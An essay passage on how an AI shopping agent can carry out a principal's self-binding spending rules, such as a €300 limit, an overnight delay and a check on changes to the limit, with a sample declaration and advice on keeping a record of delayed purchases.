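Each rule is best for one of the requests. Waiting suits the coat because a day's delay does little harm and gives her a chance to reconsider. It suits the washing machine less well because she would almost certainly still want one tomorrow. A wait that stops 70% of regrettable deposits to the betting site still lets too many through, so this principal has good reason to let the declaration override his present wish. His case resembles a self-binding directive, since he knows from experience what he will ask for and why he will be wrong.

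An agent is less able than a psychiatrist to judge whether its principal is thinking clearly, so it should not have to guess from her spelling whether she is tired. The declaration can instead name conditions that software can check, such as the time, the amount or the type of shop. The declaration also needs less justification than a psychiatric directive, because nobody uses force. The translator can still buy the coat herself with another card, so the rule can only slow her down.

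She might write:

> The €300 limit is there to stop me as well as you. If I ask you to go over it, tell me what the month's total would be, wait until 9:00 the next day and ask me again. If I don't answer, don't buy. Skip the wait if something we need every day has broken. If I change the limit, apply a lower one at once and a higher one a day later.

Without the last two sentences, she could avoid the wait at 23:15 by raising the limit to €500 and then asking for the coat. The software that enforces the limit should also enforce the delay, and accept changes only after she has logged in separately. Otherwise the agent might lift the limit because of a message someone else sent in her name.

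When she confirms a purchase, the agent should also ask whether it is an exception or the limit should change. If she has just had a good month, she may want a higher limit from now on, but the agent shouldn't infer that from one coat. It should also record which requests it delayed and what became of them. The record gives her a rough estimate of how well the wait works, though a request she forgot will look the same as one she decided against. If she confirms nine of the next ten, the limit is probably too low and she should revise it, but if she drops seven, she has good reason to keep it.
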